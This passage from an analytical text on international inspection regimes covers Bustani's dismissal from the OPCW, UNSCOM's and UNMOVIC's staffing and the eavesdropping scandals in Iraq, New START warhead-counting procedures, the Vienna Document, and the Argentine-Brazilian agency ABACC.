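Bustani, who later took the dissenters' side over Douma, had himself fallen out with powerful members. A Brazilian diplomat, he had led the OPCW since it opened, and in 2000 the members reappointed him unopposed for a second term, to run until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanaging the organization's money, demoralising its staff and pursuing ill-considered initiatives.

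Bustani believed the United States wanted him out because he had been trying to persuade Saddam Hussein's government to join the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors to Iraq while the Bush administration was building its case that Iraq had illegal weapons. American officials denied this. The OPCW did have serious financial problems, partly because members paid late, so the official complaints had some basis. But the United States had supported his reappointment less than two years earlier, and its campaign against him became urgent just as he was making progress with Iraq.

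In March the Executive Council rejected an American motion of no confidence. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, amid warnings that it might withhold its dues, which were more than a fifth of the budget. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excluded abstentions, so the votes of fewer than half the participating states were enough to remove him.

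He took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. It reasoned that an international official whom governments can remove at will is not independent of them. By then the OPCW had a new Director-General, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

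## UN inspections in Iraq: borrowed experts, then UN staff

By the time Bustani tried to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, UN inspectors had spent more than seven years looking for Iraq's weapons. The first inspection organization, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), operated from 1991 to 1999, and governments lent and paid most of its staff. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its own staff.

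The Security Council created UNSCOM in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 km, and the plants that made them. UNSCOM was to find these and oversee their destruction. The IAEA, which had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the war, dealt with the nuclear side. Under an exchange of letters in May, inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy documents, question officials and take samples out of the country. Iraq accepted these terms after losing the war, and few other states would agree to them.

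### Experts on loan

In 1991 no international organization had inspectors for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. UNSCOM therefore used seconded experts, people lent by a government that usually keeps paying their salaries. Many came from national defence laboratories or had advised governments in the talks on a chemical weapons ban. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), UNSCOM usually paid only their travel and living costs. Governments also lent UNSCOM aircraft, laboratories and secure radios, often with technicians to run them.

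UNSCOM borrowed experts partly because it lacked money. The Council had decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but until 1996 Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, warned that he would have to start closing down in January unless oil money arrived. The money came at the end of the year, but UNSCOM kept borrowing staff, probably because it needed their specialist knowledge as much as their free labour. In 1998 governments were lending it more than 40 of the 60 or so people in its New York office.

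The arrangement let UNSCOM quickly put its first team in Iraq, by June 1991. However, in the early years lent staff stayed for only a few months to a year, and most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections. UNMOVIC also acknowledged that it was sometimes "difficult to demonstrate objectively" that lent staff answered only to UNSCOM.

### What UNSCOM found and destroyed

UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent. It also demolished al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents. These results compare well with what the 1991 bombing achieved against the same programmes.

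Iraq had secretly destroyed other weapons itself. In March 1992 it admitted destroying over 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles that it had never declared. Doing so without international supervision breached Resolution 687, and it caused trouble for the next decade because inspectors could not rule out that Iraq had kept some of the weapons. They could dig up fragments and compare them with Iraqi records, but the records were incomplete.

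The biological programme was the hardest to uncover. Iraq denied having had an offensive one, but inspectors learned that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Ekeus raised his suspicions with the Council in December 1994. Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in July 1995, and disclosed much more after the head of its weapons industry, Hussein Kamel, defected in August. Iraqi officials then took Ekeus to a farm where they had hidden a large collection of documents. The inspectors had found evidence of the programme before Kamel defected, though accounts usually credit his defection with exposing it.

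From 1993, UNSCOM also installed cameras and sensors at factories that might make weapons again. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq halted its secret missile projects once this monitoring was fully working, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC was describing the success of its own system, but the timing fits a deterrent effect.

### Two eavesdropping operations

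Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 6 January that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that there was no evidence, "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, also denied the charge.

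Within two days US officials had confirmed much of the story. Their account is in a Post article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. By 1995 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq was systematically hiding weapons and documents. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, suggested listening to the Iraqi security forces' radios to learn how Iraq was hiding them, and asked Israel for scanners. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In the recordings, Iraqi officials warned sites that a team was coming and gave orders to hide things, but the transcripts came too late to help that day's inspection.

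The people who hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same coded frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who could follow their signals could learn about both. Ekeus briefed Council members on this in early 1997. In March 1998 the United States took over the listening and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize Saddam. UNSCOM had no way to check this claim, and some of its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged a visit to NSA headquarters to show them the raw material.

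On 2 March Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not authorized. Inspectors had collected the tapes from UNSCOM's cameras by hand until 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These communications had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the operation, but the US government kept it from Ekeus and Butler.

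The evidence for the second operation, which comes from unnamed US officials and classified documents, is weaker than for the first. Ekeus doubted that the operation took place because Iraqi counterintelligence agents were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. But although the US government had firmly denied placing agents on UN teams, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denial when Gellman asked about this operation. It probably happened, although no government has publicly confirmed it.

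The staffing system would have made such an operation much easier. UNSCOM's director of operations, Colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the relays' chief designer over how little the designer disclosed about his work. But both men were on loan from the US government, which eventually recalled Moore. The first operation raised a different problem, because UNSCOM's own chairman had approved it. UNSCOM could collect signals but not decode them, so it depended on governments that could.

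Iraq had stopped cooperating on 31 October 1998, and Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes, so the revelations did not end the inspections. The eavesdropping cannot explain Iraq's obstruction either, since that began in 1991, when Iraqis fired shots to stop a nuclear team from photographing trucks and later held another team in a car park for four days. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, Findlay (2020) argues that recruiting experts in intelligence methods made operational sense in a case as difficult as Iraq. He thinks the Council disbanded UNSCOM because it seemed too close to Western intelligence agencies, an impression Iraq was able to exploit.

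### UNMOVIC's new rules

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284 of 17 December 1999. China, France and Russia did not support the resolution because they feared a repeat of UNSCOM's mistakes, according to the Acronym Institute's *More Preparations Without Progress for UNMOVIC*. The resolution made UNMOVIC's staff subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars UN employees from seeking or accepting instructions from any government.

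Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became chairman and set out the details in an organizational plan that the United Nations (2000) published in April. The UN would pay the staff, and UNMOVIC would take free experts from governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. The main changes were these:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts | On loan from governments, which paid their salaries | UN employees, including those on short contracts |
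| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets and donations, then a share of Iraq's oil revenue | A share of Iraq's oil revenue from the start |
| Training | Usually a few days to a week before an inspection | A compulsory course before joining the staff or the reserve list |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly bought through the UN |
| Samples sent abroad | Sometimes tested by one national laboratory; none shared with Iraq | Tested by at least two laboratories; a portion for Iraq and another kept for reference |
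| Intelligence | Governments supplied it, and also decoded UNSCOM's recordings | Governments could supply it but got none in return |

The rule on samples may have mattered as much as the employment contracts. Iraq had disputed several results from national laboratories, and UNSCOM usually had no spare material for a second test. Under the new rules, Iraq could run its own test, and a sceptical third state could compare results from two laboratories.

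The British government seems to have taken UNMOVIC's independence seriously. When a member of parliament asked in October 2002 how many Britons worked there, the minister replied that there were seven full-time "as far as we are aware" and that UNMOVIC had no obligation to tell him (Hansard 2002). He would have known the number if the government had been lending and paying the inspectors itself.

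The change meant losing experienced staff. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC was able to start again because Iraq refused to admit it for almost three years, which gave Blix time to recruit and train people. In a sudden crisis, he would have had to either delay inspections or borrow experts from governments.

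### Under threat of invasion

Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November, the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed on 27 November. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN team had inspected before. The IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites. UNMOVIC had over 200 people in Iraq at the end of February, compared with up to 100 at UNSCOM's Baghdad centre in 1998.

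Iraq generally let these teams in promptly, which it had often refused to do for UNSCOM. The new contracts deserve little of the credit. More than 100,000 American and British troops were gathering around Iraq, a threat that UNSCOM never had behind it after 1991. UNMOVIC's job was also somewhat different. UNSCOM had already destroyed most of the weapons and mapped the programmes, so UNMOVIC, which inherited its archive, was looking for whatever was left. It worked in Iraq for less than four months, too short a time for relations to sour as they had over UNSCOM's seven years. In January 2003 Saddam repeated the old accusation that inspectors were doing intelligence work, despite their UN contracts, but nobody produced evidence against UNMOVIC's inspectors like the evidence against UNSCOM.

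### What they told the Council

Blix's reports satisfied neither side. On 27 January he told the Council that Iraq was cooperating on access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted the need to disarm. He also raised questions about old stocks, including some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Iraq's records did not account for. On 14 February he said that his teams had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. On 7 March he estimated that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. At the same meeting ElBaradei said that IAEA inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

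The American and British governments were much more certain. A British dossier of September 2002 claimed that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Council satellite images of what he called decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. They were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*.

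After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. This American-led team had over a thousand people, including British and Australian members. It could question prisoners and read captured documents, and no Iraqi government could keep it out. It published its main conclusions in the autumn of 2004.

| Subject | American or British claim | UN and IAEA inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
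|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges and seeking uranium from Africa | The tubes were probably for rockets; documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of agent | Some empty munitions; old stocks still unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only a few old munitions remained |
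| Biological | Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents | No evidence of them | No evidence of them |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the range limit | The Al Samoud 2 did so, and Iraq had begun to destroy it | Iraq was developing missiles beyond the limit |

The inspectors were right in every row of the table where they reached a conclusion. They left the question of chemical weapons open, which annoyed Washington but fairly described the evidence. Blix criticized the Americans for treating missing paperwork as proof of hidden weapons. The Arms Control Association concludes that the Survey Group, with more time, resources and access, arrived at "essentially the same result" as the UN and the IAEA.

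The Survey Group's findings are especially persuasive because it worked for the governments that had gone to war over these weapons and badly wanted to find some, and because its head by 2004 was Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy, who two years earlier had published an article called "The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq". He also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended, so UNMOVIC's results in early 2003 did not guarantee how Iraq would behave after the inspectors left.

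### Intelligence in one direction

Inspectors need help from governments because they can't search a whole country at random. Two states showed satellite and aerial images to UNSCOM, helping it spot Iraq moving weapons parts and secretly destroying missiles.

Inspections can also show a government that its intelligence is wrong. Blix said after the war that his teams had visited about three dozen sites on intelligence tips. They found something at only three, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. The repeated failure of the best leads should have been a warning in early 2003 that estimates based on the same sources needed another look. But Vice President Dick Cheney had called inspections "at best useless" before they began, and the administration mostly took the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons.

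Passing secrets back to governments does harm in several ways. It gives the inspected state a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, because even a state with no banned weapons has troops and leaders to protect. It also puts inspectors in danger. Butler's team stopped carrying the scanners partly because it feared what would happen if Iraqis found them. Finally, it casts doubt on colleagues who knew nothing about it. Butler told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story of the hidden antennas was true.

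James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, argued that any damage would be limited to Iraq, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary and UNSCOM was a unique case. But voluntary participation seems to make wider damage more likely. Iraq had to admit inspectors whether or not it trusted them, whereas a state can decline to join a voluntary treaty because of what happened to Iraq.

Blix responded that intelligence "must be one-way only". It would enter UNMOVIC through him or a single office, and only staff who needed it would see it. He promised to remove anyone he caught working for another agency. Governments could still learn from UNMOVIC under this rule. His officials could talk to a government about its tips and indicate what else would interest them, from which an intelligence service could infer something about where the inspectors were looking. The United States could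 also learn a good deal from his reports to the Council. The rule did stop UNMOVIC from handing over its raw data, but governments got less in return for their intelligence and may have shared less of it as a result.

Buying its own equipment probably protected UNMOVIC more than the staffing rule did, because it no longer needed a foreign government to install and service its cameras. But UNMOVIC still accepted a few specialists on loan, mainly medical staff and communications technicians, and the Americans who had built UNSCOM's camera relays had also been communications technicians.

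## US-Russian treaties and the Vienna Document: rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missiles in 1988. Each sent its own officers and officials, and nobody expected them to be neutral. The two countries never tried to make their inspectors independent of governments, as Blix did when he wrote UNMOVIC's rules.

The main difference from Antarctic observation is that the two sides agree beforehand on nearly everything about the visits. The table compares the Antarctic rules with those of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026.

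| | Antarctic Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | No limit | 18 a year for each side |
| Places | Anywhere in Antarctica | Listed military sites, including some former ones |
| Inspectors | Any nationals a state names, with no right to object | Up to 300 listed nationals, to whom the other side can object on set grounds |
| Equipment | No rules | An agreed list, and the host examines each item |
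| Food, lodging and local transport | The inspecting state arranges its own | The host pays |
| Report | Goes to all parties, and normally to the public | Stays with the two governments |
| Disputes | No standing body | A joint commission |

### Teams at the factory gate

For decades the Soviet Union refused to have American inspectors at its missile bases. Khrushchev once told the diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors were like a cat that might promise to eat only mice but would snatch the bacon as soon as the room was empty. From the 1960s, satellites let the two countries negotiate arms limits without settling their dispute over inspectors.

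In 1986 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped Soviet objections to inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet negotiators were soon proposing kinds of inspection that the United States could not accept. American governments had been able to demand access freely while they could rely on the Soviets to refuse, but now they had to consider what Soviet officers might see in American factories.

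The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The ban was hard to verify partly because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was much like that of the banned SS-20. Satellites could not show what was inside the canisters in which missiles left the factory. American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk and X-rayed canisters at the gate, while a Soviet team watched a plant near Salt Lake City that had helped make the banned Pershing II.

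American teams carried out about 60 percent of the 851 INF inspections conducted over 13 years. Some of the Soviet and Russian inspections took place in the five West European countries that had hosted American missiles. These countries had to admit the inspectors, but the treaty gave them no right to send their own to the Soviet Union.

The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last of the missiles had been eliminated. In 2004 the Arms Control Association thought that continuing them for so long was probably "verification overkill". By the time the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a new missile that broke the ban, neither side had a right to inspect. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's canister. The United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew, and left the treaty that August.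 Its NATO allies supported the accusation, largely on the basis of American intelligence. Other governments had two contradictory accounts and no report from anyone outside the dispute.

### Quotas and names

The United States and Russia used inspection much more under START I, signed in 1991, and New START, which took effect in February 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the warhead limit counted the warheads actually on missiles, but only one for each bomber, however many it could carry.

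Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with missiles or bombers ready for use, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. It could not make more than two inspections of either type at the same site in a year. Neither side had the right to visit a suspicious building elsewhere, so each relied on its satellites and other intelligence to look for hidden missiles.

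New START restricted a host's power to reject inspectors more than the IAEA's rules do. A state can refuse an IAEA inspector without giving a reason, but under New START it could object only to someone whom it had charged with a crime, convicted or expelled, or who had already broken the inspection rules. The host could reject pilots and other aircrew simply as unacceptable. The stronger protection for inspectors makes sense because rejecting the other side's best missile experts would have damaged the inspections much more than rejecting a pilot.

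The quotas were small compared with the number of weapons, so the inspections worked as spot checks on a large exchange of data. Each missile and bomber had its own permanent number, and each side had to tell the other when it moved them. Edward Warner, the US Defense Secretary's representative at the negotiations, told a Senate committee that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other had a good chance of noticing discrepancies (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

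### One inspection, step by step

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains how a Type One inspection was supposed to go. The example here is an American visit to a Russian missile base, but Russian teams had the same rights in the United States.

The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice of an inspection, without saying which site it wanted to visit. Up to ten inspectors then flew to one of two Russian points of entry, where Russian escorts examined their equipment in case somebody had altered it to collect other information. UNSCOM's camera relays in Iraq had shown that this precaution was sensible. The inspectors could not use cameras and had to ask the escorts to photograph anything in dispute.

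Within four hours of arriving, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had an hour to restrict activity there. No missile could leave, nor could any closed vehicle or container large enough to hide one, and nobody could open a silo or start work on the warheads. Russia had to get the team to the base within 24 hours of the leader naming it. If more than half of the base's missiles were away, the team could choose another site or go home without using up one of its ten inspections.

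At the base, the escorts had an hour to brief the team. They gave the number of missiles and the number of warheads on each one, and the team leader then picked a missile to check. Russia therefore had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would choose.

If a state gave false figures for one missile in ten and inspectors chose a missile at random, a single inspection would have a 10 percent chance of finding a false figure. Ten inspections, the annual quota, would have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If only one missile in a hundred had a false figure, the chance over ten inspections would fall to just under 10 percent. Inspectors could therefore detect cheating on a scale that might affect the military balance, but they would probably miss a few extra warheads.

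### Counting warheads under covers

A missile's warheads sit beneath a protective shroud on its front section. Each is inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat as it falls through the atmosphere. The exact shape of these cones is secret, so the inspectors had to count them without seeing them. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* describes the method.

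The inspectors confirmed the silo's position with a satellite receiver and watched the door open, normally from within 50 metres. If the crew removed the front section, the inspectors followed the vehicle carrying it to a building, which they had the right to search for other warheads. They could then guard or seal the exits while the crew, out of sight, took off the shroud and put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle. The inspectors could measure rigid covers before the crew fitted them, which made it harder to hide two warheads under one cover.

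Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five metres away. If the escorts had declared three warheads, the inspectors should have been able to count three covered cones. Afterwards they could search the building and the space under the shroud in case the crew had removed a warhead.

A front section can also carry objects that aren't warheads, such as decoys and ballast. If the escorts said that an object was not nuclear, they had to satisfy the inspectors that this was true. They could choose to use a neutron detector for this, since plutonium gives off neutrons. In the simplest case, the escorts moved the object at least 50 metres from the warheads. They also measured the background radiation twice and used the average to work out a threshold:

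*threshold = background + 4 × √background*

For a background of 200 counts, the square root is 14.14 and four times that is 56.56, so the threshold is 256.56, which the rules round up to 257. If two readings from the object averaged 257 or less, both sides accepted that it was not nuclear. A background count of 200 normally varies by about 14 in either direction, so a non-nuclear object would hardly ever exceed the threshold by chance. The detector recorded only the number of neutrons, which reveals very little about a weapon's design. The test's main weakness is that highly enriched uranium gives off few neutrons, so a warhead without plutonium might have passed as non-nuclear.

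The two countries took a long time to accept checks this close. START I gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. In *Deter and Downsize*, Anderson and McDonald (2017) argue that decades of experience with inspections made both sides willing to allow more intrusive ones. This is plausible, since each side had learned to protect its secrets during a visit and had seen how the other behaved.

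### A report for two readers

The team leader wrote the report before leaving the site, in two originals, each in English and Russian. It contained facts, such as the numbers declared and seen, and had no section for assessing whether Russia was complying with the treaty. The inspectors could add comments or describe anything ambiguous, and the escorts could add explanations. The team leader and an escort signed it, and each government kept an original.

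This procedure left room for disagreement within the report itself, which the OPCW did not manage over Douma. But only the two governments were entitled to read the report, and inspectors could publicly disclose what they had learned only if both agreed. Other states knew the visits were taking place and could see the overall figures the two countries published, but they had to trust the two governments about the rest.

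Unresolved questions went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met at least twice a year. Either side could raise any question about the treaty, but the meetings were confidential, and the commission could settle nothing unless both sides agreed. It was better suited to technical problems than to serious accusations. A U.S. Department of Defense document gives an example from START I, whose own joint commission dealt with the covers Russia used when inspectors counted warheads on the SS-25. The two sides recorded the cover's dimensions, including its 229 cm length, and added measurements and seals to confirm that Russia had fitted it as agreed.

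### Retaliation in kind

A host had good reason to follow the rules even without a commission telling it to. If Russia kept an American team waiting or covered more than it should, the United States could do the same to the next Russian team. American staff were more aware of this than most, because the same agency inspected sites abroad and escorted foreign inspectors at home. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency's inspection directorate had over 600 employees in 2004. That is more than twice the number of inspectors the IAEA has for the whole world, though not all of the 600 were inspectors.

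The State Department counts 328 inspections under New START between 2011 and 2020. Each country was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years, so both must have used almost their entire quota throughout. The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and while the INF Treaty was collapsing. This is the best evidence for reciprocal inspection, because no majority vote or outside organization forced either country to continue.

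### How the inspections stopped

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. It complained that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa problems prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms, which American officials denied. New START allowed temporary exemptions for individual sites, but according to the US analysis for the Senate, these should be infrequent, as when a natural disaster damaged a base.

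The joint commission was scheduled to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting shortly beforehand. The United States had no higher body to turn to. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty. This was one party's judgement and did not change Russia's obligations.

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd for Americans to expect to inspect such places. An inspector who works for a hostile government is more open to this objection than an international official, although Iran has made a similar complaint about the IAEA's inspectors.

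The United States responded in kind by withholding its detailed twice-yearly data from Russia, and in June 2023 it also stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. These measures did not persuade Russia to return. The threat to withhold access works only if the other side still wants access, and by 2023 Russia seems to have cared more about putting pressure on the United States over Ukraine.

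Both countries said they would continue to observe the limits on weapons. But by early 2025 the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the previous year. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but it is very hard for them to tell whether a missile inside carries three warheads or four.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. No successor was in place by mid-November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. US acceptance would not have brought the inspectors back, because the offer covered only warhead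 numbers.

President Trump wants China to join any new treaty. China considers this premature because its arsenal is much smaller, while Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the matter in Shenzhen in November. They were also considering a commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Reciprocal inspections would be harder to arrange among three or five countries than between two, because the countries would have to agree on who may inspect whom. Equal inspection quotas would also expose a much larger share of a small arsenal than of a large one.

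### The Vienna Document

European governments have had some experience with that problem. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, covers the conventional forces of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is a political commitment, not a treaty. The members exchange data on their troops and major weapons every year, give notice of large exercises, and send national teams to check this information.

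A state has to accept only three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same country. The inspecting state gives at least 36 hours' notice and sends up to four people, who have 48 hours to inspect a chosen area. Visits to individual military units to check the annual data have a separate quota of at most 15 a year for the states with the largest forces. Dozens of governments wanted to see what Russia was doing, so they could use up its three inspections early in the year and have none left for the big autumn exercises.

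Under the Vienna Document, an inspecting state sends its report to all the other members, so smaller countries learn much more than they could from New START. As in Antarctica, each report still comes from one government, though states can inspect together. Under a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, American-led teams regularly included inspectors from NATO allies and from countries outside the alliance.

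The Vienna Document gave little protection in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Latvia asked to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, and Russia refused, citing the pandemic. In February, Ukraine used another part of the document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements, but got no explanation. Russia invaded on 24 February. The refusals still had some value as a warning, because a state with nothing to hide could easily have shown it.

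Inspections in Russia ended with the invasion, and Russia stopped supplying its annual data in 2023. It did not need to withdraw formally, because the Vienna Document is not a treaty. New START had only two parties and could not continue if either refused to take part, but the Vienna Document's other members have continued to exchange data and inspect one another. However, they no longer have access to the country whose forces most of them were most anxious to watch.

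## Mixed systems: ABACC, the test-ban treaty and the UN list of experts

When Russia stopped admitting American and European inspectors, no international body could send its own in their place. Some agreements give such a body a larger role but still rely on governments for inspectors. Argentina and Brazil have done this since 1991 through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would use a list of trained inspectors, and the UN Secretary-General keeps a similar list for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The table compares these systems on the five questions about who inspects.

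| Question | ABACC | Test-ban treaty | UN Secretary-General's Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the inspector? | The two governments nominate people and a joint commission appoints them | States and the secretariat propose people for a list, and the Director-General picks the team | States propose people for a list, and the Secretary-General picks the team |
| Who pays and provides transport? | Governments pay salaries, and ABACC pays for travel | The organization | The UN, with help from governments and other organizations |
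| Who chooses the site? | ABACC's secretariat | The state requesting the inspection, if the Executive Council agrees | The Secretary-General, after a state makes an allegation |
| Who owns the report? | ABACC | The organization | The Secretary-General |
| Who judges compliance? | The joint commission and, separately, the IAEA's Board | The organization's member states | No fixed body, though the Security Council may take up the case |

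### Why Argentina and Brazil chose each other

In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil were outside the NPT and had nuclear plants that the IAEA did not inspect. In *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, Carasales (1995) writes that they competed less out of fear for their security than to keep up with each other. Carasales was an Argentine ambassador, so he had some reason to play down the danger, but the two countries had not fought a war against each other since the 1820s.

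Foreigners suggested a regional solution long before the Argentine and Brazilian governments wanted one. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history of ABACC's origins, West German diplomats proposed a South American inspection agency in 1974, when their country was preparing to sell reactors to Brazil, but Brazil was not convinced. In 1977 a US congressman suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, partly because it might reduce foreign pressure on the country's nuclear programme, but Brazil dismissed it as one individual's initiative.

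Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved after they settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina proposed mutual inspections in early 1984, according to Americas Quarterly (2015). Instead, the two countries spent several years arranging visits. Their presidents toured each other's uranium enrichment plants, and each government informed the other before announcing publicly that it had learned to enrich uranium. As Carasales points out, until 1989 none of the documents they signed contained the word "inspection".

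The visits reassured the two governments, but by 1990 both accepted that other countries would want formal verification. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became head of ABACC, described the next steps in a 1996 talk in Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published the talk as *Afternoon Session*. In July 1990 the two governments asked their technical staff to design a common system of nuclear accounts. The staff expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, as in ordinary reciprocal inspection. That November the presidents decided to add a joint agency and to negotiate with the IAEA.

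By accepting neighbours as inspectors, each government gained access to the other's plants in return. Both could also demonstrate their peaceful intentions without joining the NPT, which they then opposed. But they had spent a decade improving relations before they agreed to inspections, so ABACC is better evidence that inspections can preserve trust between former rivals than that they can create it.

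### How ABACC inspects

ABACC has a secretariat of twelve officers, six from Brazil and six from Argentina, with eleven support staff. The posts of Secretary and Deputy Secretary alternate between the two nationalities every year. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also lists 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors. They work in their countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. Brazilians inspect in Argentina and Argentines in Brazil, which ABACC says keeps the results impartial.

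In 2024 the secretariat called up 55 of these inspectors for 112 inspections and 61 visits to check the design of plants. The work took 543 inspector-days, so the average inspector spent about ten days in the field that year. ABACC covered 75 facilities, 50 of them in Argentina, and carried out an average of 2.3 inspections and visits at each. This is close to the IAEA's worldwide average, though the two agencies may not count activities the same way. The number of inspections rose to 119 in 2025, according to ABACC, and in October 2026 the agency trained ten new Argentine inspectors.

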